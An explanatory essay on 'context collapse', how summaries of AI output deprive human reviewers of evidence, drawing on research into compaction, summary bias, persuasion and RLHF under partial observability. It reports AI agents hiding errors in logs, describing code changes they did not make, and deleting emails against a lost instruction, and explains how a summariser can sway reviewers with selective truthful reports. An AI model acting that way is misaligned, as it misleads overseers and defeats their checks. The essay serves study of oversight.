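# Context collapse in AI review: what human overseers can verify from summaries

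## What human reviewers of AI output see and what they do not

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor an automated system, check its results, and intervene or overrule it when something goes wrong. Law and company policy call for it mainly where an error would do serious harm. Oversight assumes that the person approving a result can see enough to judge it. But AI systems now process far more material than one person can read, and the approver often gets a summary instead, such as a few paragraphs, a score, a chart, or a list of flagged cases.

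Some writers call the resulting problem context collapse, which here means that summarizing has removed the material a reviewer would need to verify an AI system's decision. The reviewer is whoever must approve, reject or question the output, and the summary is any condensed account that person receives. Source data means everything the system read or produced before the summary was written, including its working notes, because a reviewer may need those as much as the documents the system was given.

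### Human-in-the-loop review

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human-in-the-loop as an approach in which people take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. The paper traces the approach to three older fields. In aviation, the operator had to prevent unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, someone had to authorise consequential actions. In machine learning, people gave responses used to train the model further. Someone who approves an AI system's work today may have all these roles at once, and is often also the user who wanted the work done.

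*AgentClick* (2026) describes software for reviewing the work of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by calling other software. For example, an agent drafts an email, submits it to a server and waits. The agent acts only after a person has opened the draft in a browser, edited it if necessary and approved it. The reviewer can read everything they approve, but not necessarily the mailbox the agent drew on.

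*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, distinguishes this kind of review, in which a person reviews each output before it takes effect, from human-on-the-loop monitoring, in which a supervisor watches a system's aggregate behaviour. The distinction blurs when a single approval covers a batch. Someone who approves thousands of recommendations after reading a two-page report has formally reviewed each one, but has seen roughly what a supervisor monitoring the system would see.

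Regulators rely heavily on human review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems and be able to detect and address anomalies. The Act also calls for overseers to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without adequate checking. The AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute, recommends that organisations define and document their oversight processes. Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks offer little guidance on whether a person can realistically meet these demands at each decision point.

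Inadequate review has several names. *LAAF* contrasts "ceremonial" review, a formal sign-off, with substantive review, in which the reviewer actively questions the evidence and the reasoning. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses "fictional human oversight" for cases where the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. It lists expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection within the organisation as requirements for that capacity. Context collapse concerns the evidence. Even an expert with enough time and full authority to refuse approval cannot check a claim without the material needed to settle it.

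### The term "context collapse"

The phrase "context collapse" already had two better-known meanings. Marwick and boyd (2011), in *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, applied it to social media, where audiences that used to be separate merge into one. People present themselves differently at a job interview and at dinner with a partner, but a public post on Twitter reaches both kinds of listener at once. The speaker can no longer suit the message to the listener, though the message itself doesn't get shorter.

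Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, gave the name "context collapse" to a fault in machine learning systems that keep notes for their own later use. When a language model rewrites all its accumulated notes at each step, it may suddenly replace them with a far shorter and less informative version, and its performance drops. The model itself loses the material in this case, whereas in the oversight sense a person lacks it and the system may still have all of it. Osmani, in *Context Collapse*, uses the term more loosely for a coding agent that starts to neglect early instructions as a long conversation fills its context window.

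The use of "context collapse" to describe AI oversight is recent and informal. The earliest dated use appears to be in Bhasker (2026), *The Accelerated Swivel Chair*, a blog post of 14 June 2026 about AI that operates across thousands of data points while the human reviewer sees only a summary. Bhasker concludes that this makes verification "structurally impossible". That claim is stronger than a short post can establish, because whether verification is possible depends on what the reviewer has to verify and what else they may open. *The Oversight Fatigue Problem*, an undated contributor essay on HackerNoon, applies the phrase to an approver who signs off on a conclusion at the end of a chain of agents without seeing the steps behind it.

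*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact and narrowest definition of context collapse. It occurs when every hand-off faithfully summarises what came before and an authorised person reviews the resulting file, but that file supports a different decision from the one the original submission supports. In the broader sense, the decision does not have to change. A reviewer who approves a correct decision with no means of telling that it is correct has lost the same material, and is right only by luck. The phrase has been used only a handful of times, all within one year, so it is best treated as a label for the problem rather than an established technical term.

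### From source data to decision

Information passes from source data to model output, then to a summary, a reviewer and a decision. The model processes the source data and produces an output, typically a recommendation for each case with a stated reason. If the system is an agent, it also leaves a trace, which records its steps, tool calls and stated reasons. Mitchell and colleagues write that someone supervising an agent would have to follow its reasoning text, the tools it selects and the inputs it gives them, its plans, and its exchanges with other modules. These are spread across components, and some of them change or disappear while the agent runs.

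Even a trivial task can produce a long log. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) cites a study in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The answer is just two names, but the agents exchanged 90 messages to reach it, and the log came to 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading.

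Next, the summariser passes on only what fits in the summary. The summariser is the model or program that writes the summary, and it may be the same model that made the recommendations. The reviewer then passes on just a yes, a no or a query, and whoever carries out the decision may learn only that a person approved it.

Many AI pipelines condense information more than once, and insurers have begun to use them. Kurady and colleagues report AIG's claim that an early one made its review of business more than five times faster and raised data accuracy from 75% to over 90%. They use an imaginary insurer to show what can go wrong. Its underwriters, who decide whether to accept a risk, must properly review any flagged account before cover begins.

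The application arrives as a bundle of emails, forms, loss records and inspection reports that nobody further down the line reads in full. An intake step extracts five facts that matter:

- an ambiguous class code, which could carry materially different rates;
- a sprinkler certificate that nobody has verified;
- a large past loss, still under investigation;
- a gap in cover between earlier insurers;
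- a broker's note about pending litigation.

The next step merges the file with outside data and drops the certificate, because those data already supply a protection class. Another step condenses the file to a risk profile. It drops the gap in cover and the litigation, which match no rating factor, and records the loss as $180,000 without the words "under investigation". The packet that reaches the underwriter contains one of the five facts, the class code. The underwriter reads it carefully and accepts an account that should have gone to referral on the full submission.

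Every step passed its check, but each check compared a summary only with the file that the step had received, not with the original submission. This illustrative case explains a mechanism but does not show how often it operates.

Kurady and colleagues add that even a perfectly sceptical underwriter would have reached the same decision, because nobody can scrutinise facts that are not on the page. This is slightly overstated, since an experienced underwriter knows what a submission normally contains and might ask for the loss history. But nothing in the packet distinguishes an applicant with no pending lawsuit from one whose lawsuit was omitted along the way, and no reviewer can ask about every possible omission. Because care alone does not recover a missing fact, this problem differs from automation bias, which a reviewer can overcome by being more careful.

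Summaries take several common forms. A case digest condenses one file for the person who will decide the case. An agent's final report describes what it did, and is written after the task is over. Summarised reasoning is a shortened version of the text a model generates before answering. HackerNoon, citing the 2025 AI Agent Index, reports that 6 of 30 agents showed only summarised reasoning, without detailed tool records, while 10 gave detailed traces. A dashboard presents many outputs as counts, rates and charts. A benchmark score reduces a model's performance on a fixed set of test tasks to one number. People who use such scores to approve a model's release are also reviewers.

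### An invented case of 100,000 files

Suppose an agency must grant or refuse 100,000 applications, each with a 2,000-word case file. A model reads all the files, recommends a decision on each application, and then writes a 1,000-word report for the official who must approve the batch.

The files contain 200 million words (100,000 × 2,000). The report is 1,000 words long, so the compression ratio is 200,000 to 1, and the official gets one word for every hundred applicants. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) reviews 190 studies with 18,573 participants and puts the average silent reading rate of adults at 238 words a minute for English non-fiction. At a rounded 240 words a minute, reading the files would take about 833,000 minutes, or 13,900 hours, which is about seven working years of 2,000 hours each.

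The model's own output comes between the files and the report, and its length depends on how much the agency asks for. In the table, the output for each case is assumed to be either one word ("grant" or "refuse") or a 100-word reason.

| Material | Words | Reading time at 240 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| The report | 1,000 | 4 minutes |
| One-word recommendations for all cases | 100,000 | 7 hours |
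| Reasons of 100 words for all cases | 10 million | 690 hours |
| All the case files | 200 million | 13,900 hours |

These times cover only reading, not checking. Someone who compares dates across documents or looks up a rule will take longer, so seven years is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the work.

Seven people could read everything in a year, and an agency might think that worth paying for in some decisions, but it would use most of the labour the model was meant to save. The ratio shows that almost no individual applicant can appear in the report, but it does not measure how much important information is missing. Much of a case file may be boilerplate, and a short report can state the total number of refusals exactly.

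### Three things a reviewer may have to verify

Suppose a reviewer reads in the report that the model recommends refusing 30,000 applications, most of them because proof of income was missing. Checking that statement could mean any of three tasks, each requiring different material.

To check **whether the summary matches the output**, the official compares the report with the model's list of recommendations and reasons, without having to open a case file. A simple program can count the refusals in seconds, but someone must sort the reasons to confirm that most refusals were over proof of income.

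The official cannot tell from the list of recommendations whether the model's reasons match the source data. For example, the model's stated reason for refusing one applicant is that the file contains no proof of income. To check this, the official has to open the file, which takes a little over eight minutes if they read all 2,000 words.

To check whether the decision is right, the official needs to know the rules, and sometimes facts missing from the documents the model was given. The file may indeed lack proof of income, but the rules might accept a tax return instead, or a clerk might have put the applicant's payslip in someone else's file.

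Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. In the insurance illustration, every summary agreed with its input, but the decision was still wrong. Passi and Singh report the opposite case from their fieldwork with a computational biology laboratory. The researchers had asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The laboratory normally computed averages for each fly and then averaged across the group, but the agent used one heavily labelled fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's, so the result fell within the permitted tolerance. The researchers at first counted the run as a success, but their lead researcher later called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

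The agent's shortcut did no harm if the reader only wants that single number, but it matters a great deal to someone approving a procedure that will run again on other data, where the chosen fly may be nothing like the rest. The same researcher described a less obvious mistake. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs without errors and the plot still looks plausible, but each label may describe the wrong moment.

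The official with the 1,000-word report is responsible for whether the decisions are right. They cannot even confirm from the report alone that it matches the model's output, since they do not have the list. They can check whether the figures add up and whether 30,000 refusals looks odd compared with last year's total. But if the model wrongly refused 500 people and wrongly approved 500 others, the totals would be the same as if it had made no mistakes.

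## What is lost when model output is condensed

Even a summariser with no stake in the decision can mislead its reader, because it has to leave out most of the source data and may omit something important. Training that rewards a model for winning approval raises further problems.

### Missing facts

An omission is a fact in the source data that matters to the decision but is missing from the summary. One of the agency's 100,000 files might contain forty paragraphs on income and household, and a single line saying that the applicant already receives the same benefit under another name. A summary that covered the forty paragraphs accurately but left out that line would be useless, because the line should have settled the case.

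*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what can happen when a model relies on a summary that is missing one sentence. The researchers asked an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to look through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, and added "don't act until I tell you to". Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the software replaced it with a summary written by the same model, a step called compaction. A scripted message then told the agent to continue, without giving it permission to delete anything. The agent deleted no emails before the summary in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted some afterwards in 30 of them.

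The summaries kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary omitted the instruction (37%). Most sessions with an omission therefore had no deletions, which is one reason omissions are hard to detect from results. When the researchers repeated the instruction after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so the omission explains much of the harm but not all of it.

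In a larger test, the same researchers planted 15 instructions of this kind in long conversations and research sessions, and the summaries kept 17% of them on average. Most of the summarisers were open-weight models, but even the best, GPT-5.4-mini, ranged from 98% in one condition to 6.7% in another. Retention also depended a good deal on the length of the source. On one set of conversations, it was around 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the source grew to 100,000 tokens while the summaries stayed about the same length. The agency's report condenses its source 200,000 to 1, far more than any of these summaries did.

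### Dropped qualifications and overgeneralisation

Summaries sometimes keep a study's main finding but omit the conditions on it. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives the example of a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The original conclusion was that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. A doctor who reads only that description cannot tell how long the trial lasted or that the drug was compared with a placebo. The original conclusion also did not call the drug safe.

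Dropping a qualification often turns a claim about the people in a study into a claim about everyone like them. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three signs of this overgeneralisation: a claim about a whole category with no quantity attached ("parental warmth is protective"), a shift from past to present tense, and a recommendation where the original only described a result. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with their sources, 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles, to check whether each summary's conclusions were broader than the source's.

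DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The Claude models' rates ranged from −1% to 20%. Rates can be negative because they are the share of summaries with a broad conclusion minus the share of originals with one. For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with those by experts at NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

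These percentages measure changes in wording, and nobody checked whether the broader claims were true. A change from "did not increase" to "does not increase" counts as an overgeneralisation, though few readers would act differently because of it. Summaries presumably lead people to wrong decisions less often than they overgeneralise. The tested models date from March 2025 or earlier, but most of the newer ones did worse than the older ones, which is a reason not to assume that later models have fixed the problem.

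*Generics in science communication* (2026), which compares how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such unquantified claims, points to another cause. It argues that models learn from a published literature that underreports null results. Experts who combine several studies learn to correct for this, but a model may not.

### Averages that hide subgroups

An accurate figure can still leave out what the reviewer needs. Suppose the agency's model is wrong in 2% of its 100,000 cases, and the report gives that rate correctly. The errors might be spread evenly, or the model might be wrong in 1% of 95,000 ordinary files (950 mistakes) and 21% of 5,000 files with foreign documents (1,050 mistakes). The overall rate is the same either way, but if the errors are uneven, the official should pull those 5,000 files out of the batch.

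Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that summaries lose some kinds of instruction much more often than others. They extracted 269 requirements that users had stated in 44 real sessions with a coding agent, and had a model judge whether each one appeared in the next summary. The summaries preserved 81% of the requirements overall. They lost only 6% of the statements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The overall figure therefore understates the risk of losing an instruction such as "don't touch the billing code". A second judge model put the total loss at 24.5% instead of 19%, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between the categories is large.

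Salle and colleagues suggest that the model keeps whatever it needs to continue the task. It can continue without the instructions about what it must not do, but it can't do the task correctly without them. This is a hypothesis, but it would also explain the inbox results.

### Invented reassurance

Summaries can also contain good news that has no basis in the source data. When a coding agent proposes a change to a program, it also describes the change for a human reviewer, and anyone can check that description against the code. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) did this for 23,247 changes proposed by five agents. The researchers scored each description on whether its length suited the amount of code changed, whether the types of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task.

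About 1.7% of the descriptions clearly did not match the code. The researchers classified 432 full or partial mismatches by hand. In 45% of them, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made. For instance, a description may mention new tests when no test file has changed, leading the reviewer to rely on tests that do not exist. Another 22% left out significant changes.

The 1.7% is an average across agents, whose rates range from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. It is probably too low, because the scoring method caught only 55% of the clear mismatches in 600 descriptions that the researchers had labelled by hand, though about a quarter of the descriptions it flagged were false alarms.

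Reviewers accepted 28% of the changes with clearly mismatched descriptions and 80% of the others. That is somewhat encouraging, although the study was observational and some of the mismatched descriptions were obvious placeholders. These reviewers could also open the code, whereas the agency's official has only the report.

### Current models and human summarisers

Models current in early 2026 write good summaries by most standards, but people still do better on content. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and two other models. The material included very long documents, sets of several documents, and EU legal texts in 24 languages. Three raters judged each set of summaries without knowing who or what had written them.

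The raters ranked the human summary above each model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 higher on informativeness and faithfulness to the source, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 higher than the human summaries on coherence. The human summaries were shorter relative to their sources, so lack of space doesn't explain the gap in content. Four automatic methods that check individual claims against outside knowledge also scored the human summaries higher, by 0.04 to 0.13.

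These differences between averages are modest, and they don't measure how often a summary lacks a fact that would have changed a decision. They matter for oversight mainly because the models were stronger in fluency than in content, so a reviewer who assumes that a well-written summary is complete may miss omissions.

### What a summary is worth to a decision-maker

How much a loss matters depends on the decision. In the early 1950s the American statistician David Blackwell proved, as part of a broader theorem, that a summary computed from data can never be worth more to an ideal decision-maker than the data itself. Anyone who holds the data can produce the summary and do whatever its reader would have done, so they can always match the reader and may be able to do better. This holds even if the summariser works partly at random, as language models usually do, because the holder of the data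 could run it too.

The theorem's converse is also true. If nobody could produce summary B by degrading summary A, then B is more useful for at least one decision. So if one digest keeps an applicant's income records and another keeps their residence records, which is better depends on what the official has to decide.

The value of a summary can vary. Suppose the official gets a short digest of every file, and five per cent of the files contain a disqualifying fact. Approving one of those files counts as a loss of 100, refusing a sound file counts as a loss of 10, and a correct decision counts as no loss.

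Without a digest, the average loss per file is 5 if the official approves everyone (0.05 × 100) and 9.5 if the official refuses everyone (0.95 × 10), so the official should approve everyone.

If the digests now include the disqualifying fact for 60% of the files that contain it, and never invent it, the official refuses whenever the fact appears. When it doesn't appear, the file still has about a 2.1% chance of containing it, since digests omit the fact for 2% of all files and 97% of all digests look clean. The expected loss from approving a file with a clean-looking digest is then about 2.1, compared with about 9.8 for refusing it, so the official approves. The average loss across all files is 2 per file (0.02 × 100), compared with 0 for someone who reads every file in full.

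If approving a disqualified applicant carries a loss of 1,000, the same clean digest no longer justifies approval, because the average loss from approving is now about 20.6, while the loss from refusing is still 9.8. The official should refuse every applicant regardless of what the digest contains, and would have done the same without it, so the digest has no value.

| Cost of approving a disqualified file | Loss per file without a digest | Loss with the digest | Loss with the full file |
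|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 (approve all) | 2 | 0 |
| 300 | 9.5 (refuse all) | 6 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 9.5 (refuse all) | 9.5 | 0 |

The digests are equally accurate in every row. In the last one, the agency would turn away 95,000 sound applicants to keep out 5,000 unsound ones. The digests wouldn't change any decisions unless they kept the disqualifying fact more than 81% of the time.

All this assumes the official knows how often the digests miss the fact. An official who believes the digests are complete would approve every clean-looking file. At a cost of 1,000, the loss would then be 20 per file, more than twice the loss from ignoring the digests. A summary can therefore harm a person who trusts it too much, though not an ideal decision-maker, who can disregard it.

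Blackwell's decision-maker is also ideal in that they read without effort and never miss anything. Real officials get tired, and after hundreds of files they may miss the line that matters. Suppose they notice the disqualifying fact in only half of the full files. At the original cost of 100, their loss is 2.5 per file, which is worse than with the digest. In this example, the digest gives a lower loss whenever readers of the full file catch fewer than 60% of the facts, even without counting the time saved. Zhang and colleagues remark in passing that people often benefit from concise generalisation while language models do better with long, detailed material, though they tested only models. The theorem is therefore a reason to keep the full files, but not a reason to avoid giving people summaries.

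Salle and colleagues have some evidence on that last point, again with models as the readers. They varied how soon a summary replaced an agent's history in tasks such as rebuilding a program from scratch. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, earlier and more frequent summaries had no measurable effect on scores. The agents could reopen their work on disk when they needed a detail, but the rules of the task existed only in the conversation, so an agent could not look up a rule once a summary had dropped it.

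### Repeated summarising

Blackwell's reasoning applies again whenever someone summarises a summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) applies it to agents that write each new summary from the last one, which can only discard more information. *ConCise* (2026) reaches the same conclusion through the data processing inequality, a result in information theory. It implies that a summary carries no more information about the right answer than its source did, though it may carry as much. If the official only wants to know how many applications the model refused, a correct total keeps all the information needed, however many times it is copied.

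*MaxIM* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that if each update loses at most ε of the information relevant to the answer, then t updates lose at most t × ε. For example, thirty updates that each lose at most 0.1 bits would lose at most 3 bits in total. This bound is reassuring only if ε is small, which is not guaranteed.

Zhang and colleagues used the term "context collapse" for a sudden, large loss of information in systems that rewrite their own notes. After 60 rounds in their case study, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the model solved 66.7% of its tasks. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, a ratio of about 150 to 1, and accuracy fell to 57.1%. The model had scored 63.7% without any notes, so the shortened notes seem to have been worse than having none. However, this was a single episode with one method and doesn't show how common such collapses are.

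Gradual loss is better documented. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) describes an experiment in which a 195-word news story about library renovations went through 100 steps. At each step, a fresh copy of Gemini 3.0 Flash received the previous version and passed on "the important parts". The researchers tracked 26 details from the story. Across 100 separate runs, an average of 8.8 details remained at the end, and the text had shrunk to about 50 words. Few real pipelines have close to 100 steps, but most of the loss came in the first 20.

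The city's name survived in every run. Quotations and percentages mostly disappeared, and hedges disappeared fastest, with half gone after one step. One hedge came from a councilman who opposed the project and warned that the budget was "likely to increase". Without "likely", his forecast may read as an established fact.

In a second test, Ghafouri and Ferrara found that repetition can make claims sound either more or less certain. They wrote ten versions of a text on artificial sweeteners, from extremely tentative to absurdly confident, and relayed each in the same way. The cautious versions became bolder and the confident ones milder, until nearly all had the same moderate tone. The gap between the extremes fell from 4.8 points to 0.6 on a ten-point scale. After enough steps, then, readers can tell almost nothing from a summary's tone about how strong the evidence was. People who read relayed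 texts still found them more credible than the originals, though they remembered fewer of the facts.

Salle and colleagues counted the rules missing from successive summaries of long programming tasks. The tasks had three rules against cheating: no copying the original program, no internet access, and no building on someone else's implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Models differed widely; over the whole experiment, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

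Part of that rise may be another misleading average. The two GPT models, which lost the most rules, also wrote 15 to 28 summaries per run when the researchers set the lowest length limit, so the figures for late summaries may come mainly from the models that were worst at keeping rules. Still, no later summary can restore a rule once every copy has gone from the agent's context, so some compounding is hard to avoid.

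### The effect of the summarising instruction

What a summary keeps also depends on the prompt, and a vague prompt leaves much of that choice to the model. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) describes a small test in which three models were given the same prompt to describe each of 100 news articles briefly. GPT-4.1 wrote 87 words on average, Qwen-3.5 wrote 133 and Gemini-3 wrote 146. An agency that switched models without changing its prompt could get much shorter digests.

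Asking for accuracy may not help. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised conclusion nearly doubled compared with a plain request for a summary. The share of medical abstracts that DeepSeek overgeneralised rose from 29% to 67%, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share fell from 14% to 8%. They speculate that mentioning the error made it more likely, but they didn't test this. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower when the temperature, which controls how random the output is, was set to 0 instead of 0.7.

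Naming the material that must survive seems more promising, but the results are uneven. Salle and colleagues explicitly asked models to include constraints that should persist, and the models dropped them anyway. Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b two summarising prompts, one from Anthropic and one from an agent program called Pi. With the Pi prompt, the model kept more of the users' instructions in two settings, by 14.5 percentage points on average, and slightly fewer in a third. A prompt aimed specifically at such instructions helped, but fewer than 40% of them survived in long chats.

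Wang and colleagues preserved far more of the users' standing instructions when they stopped relying on the summariser to keep them. A small model read each user message separately and copied any standing instruction into a list, which the software attached to the summary. The lists contained 90% to 95% of the instructions, while the ordinary summaries had kept between 1% and 12% on average. The small model only had to check one short message at a time for instructions, and nothing condensed its list afterwards. Zhang and colleagues used a related remedy for collapsing notes, in which the system adds or edits individual entries and never rewrites the whole.

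The agency could borrow this design by having a model check each file against a list of disqualifying facts and report every match. If the model caught 90% of them without false alarms, the loss per file would fall from 9.5 to 5 in the version of the example with the highest loss. It is not known whether a rate measured on chat instructions would hold for case files. The method also works only for facts on the list. As *Context Compaction Theory* points out, a summary fixed before a question arrives cannot depend on that question, so an official who later suspects an unlisted kind of fraud would have to go back to the files.

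## When the summary's author is rewarded for approval

In practice, whoever supplies the summariser often has something to gain from the official's decision, which the discussion so far has left out. The company that supplies the agency's software may earn a fee for every batch the official approves, and it may adjust the summarising prompt to make approval more likely.

Training can produce the same bias even if nobody chooses it and the model has no intent to mislead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. The developer then trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer reports of finished work to reports that mention gaps, and cannot see whether the work was finished, training will make claims of finished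 work more common, whether or not they are true.

If training or an operator has biased a summariser towards winning approval, it will mostly leave out unfavourable facts. The official therefore can't expect the omissions to cancel out, as they might if the summariser had no stake in the decision and left out favourable and unfavourable facts alike.

### Persuasion without false statements

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyzes how far someone can sway a rational decision-maker without stating a falsehood. In its example, a judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but he must report the results in full.

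The same numbers apply to a reviewer and a summariser. Suppose an AI system proposes 100 actions, of which 30 are sound, and the reviewer approves any action that is at least 50% likely to be sound. Without a report, the reviewer rejects all 100. With a complete report, they approve 30. But the summariser can choose a weaker check that all 30 sound actions and 30 of the 70 unsound ones pass, then truthfully report which actions passed. Half of the 60 that passed are sound, so the reviewer approves all 60, even if they know exactly how the check works and why the summariser chose it.

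This report does not make the reviewer more accurate. A reviewer who follows it is right in 70 cases out of 100 (30 correct approvals and 40 correct refusals), the same number as one who refuses everything.

No reporting rule can get more than 60 approvals from this reviewer. A rational reviewer's confidence, averaged over all the reports they might receive, must equal the 30% they started with. If they approve only at a confidence of q or more, the share of approvals can't exceed 0.3/q, so a stricter reviewer is harder to exploit. Robertson extends the example to a loss-averse judge. If convicting an innocent person hurts this judge twice as much as a correct verdict pleases them, they need 75% confidence to convict, and the maximum conviction rate falls to 40%.

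The model also applies to the agency's digests. In the earlier example, when approving an unsound file meant a loss of 1,000, digests were useless unless they kept the disqualifying fact more than 81% of the time. A summariser that gained from approvals would keep it almost exactly 81% of the time. The official would then approve all 95,000 sound files and about 950 of the 5,000 unsound ones, with an average loss of 9.5 per file, the same as if the official had refused every file. When the loss from approving an unsound file was only 100, the official approved every file by default, so the summariser would do best to leave the fact out of every digest.

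Several of the model's assumptions fail in practice. For example, it assumes, as with the digests, that the reviewer knows the reporting rule. A reviewer who trusts a clean report too much might approve all 100 actions, not just 60.

The summariser is also assumed to stick to its rule after seeing the results. If it could call any action sound, a reviewer who realised this would ignore the report and refuse every action, including the 30 sound ones. Being unable to commit can therefore hurt the summariser too. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies partial commitment, where a report follows the announced rule only with some probability and otherwise contains whatever the interested party likes.

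Kamenica (2019) notes that full commitment isn't always necessary. The outcome is the same if the sender publicly chooses how much to find out and then decides which findings to disclose, as long as the receiver can verify what the sender discloses. The model also assumes that both sides start from the same estimate of how many actions are sound. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops this assumption and considers a prosecutor who doesn't know the judge's starting belief.

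### Feedback from partial observations

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF teaches an agent when the rater sees only part of what the agent did, a condition called partial observability. Unlike Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, the rater doesn't know the rule the agent follows.

In their model, the agent's behaviour has a true value to the rater, but the rater sees only observations, such as the lines of a log. The rater uses these to form a belief about what happened, and judges the behaviour by its expected value under that belief. When comparing two logs, the rater usually prefers the one with the higher expected value, and does so more reliably when the gap is large. Standard RLHF treats these preferences as if the rater had seen everything. Given unlimited comparisons, it therefore selects the behaviour that looks best to the rater on average,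 even if another behaviour has a higher true value.

Lang and colleagues measure two kinds of error. The overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true value, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. They then define two failures by comparing an agent with a reference agent, usually one that behaves in the truly best way:

- **Deceptive inflation** means that the agent has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and also a higher apparent score.
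- **Overjustification** means that the agent has a lower average underestimation error than the reference but also a lower true score. It gives up something of real value to make a good impression.

They illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would leave the adviser better informed but waste the time they could have spent planning.

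The paper's main theorem compares an agent that is optimal for the apparent score but not the true score with an agent for which the reverse is true. If each state of the world always produces the same observation, the first agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the second.

The proof starts from the fact that an agent's apparent score minus its true score equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. Because the first agent looks better than the second but is actually worse, this difference must be larger for the first agent. Its overestimation error must therefore be higher than the second's, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation error must be lower, which is overjustification.

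In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software for a user. It first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point to the user. It may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips. The user gains another 10 points if this succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages. If it hides a failure, the user loses a further r points, because they would have wanted to know about it.

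Suppose that r is 1 and the installation succeeds half the time. The log shows a success, which brings the total to 11, and it also shows a failure with normal logging, which brings the total to −4. A hidden failure is actually worth −5, but its log shows only the driver, exactly as if the agent had installed the driver and stopped, which is worth 1. A user who thinks there is a 20% chance that such a log conceals a failure values it at −0.2 (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × −5), which is much better than the −4 for a failure logged normally.

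| Behaviour | True score | Apparent score at 20% suspicion | Apparent score at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to install, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try to install, suppress errors | 3.0 | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −0.2 | −4.4 |

When the user's suspicion is 20%, RLHF selects the agent that suppresses errors, and the user overestimates its work by 2.4 points on average, which is deceptive inflation. RLHF selects the honest agent only if the user's suspicion exceeds 5/(5 + r), which is about 83% here.

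Greater suspicion can also lead to worse behavior. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the driver, for a true score of 1. But a user with 90% suspicion rates the resulting quiet log at −4.4, while an open attempt to install CUDA scores −2.5 on average. In this example of overjustification, RLHF selects the attempt, which will probably fail, because stopping would look like a cover-up.

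The theorem shows that these failures can occur, but not how large they are. It also assumes an idealised rater who weighs every possible course of events, whereas real people form beliefs about a few features that matter to them. If the rater knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly, the apparent and true scores would be equal and the problem would disappear. The model may understate the risk from summaries, because it assumes that observations depend only on what happened, while an agent that writes its own report can more directly affect what the reviewer sees.

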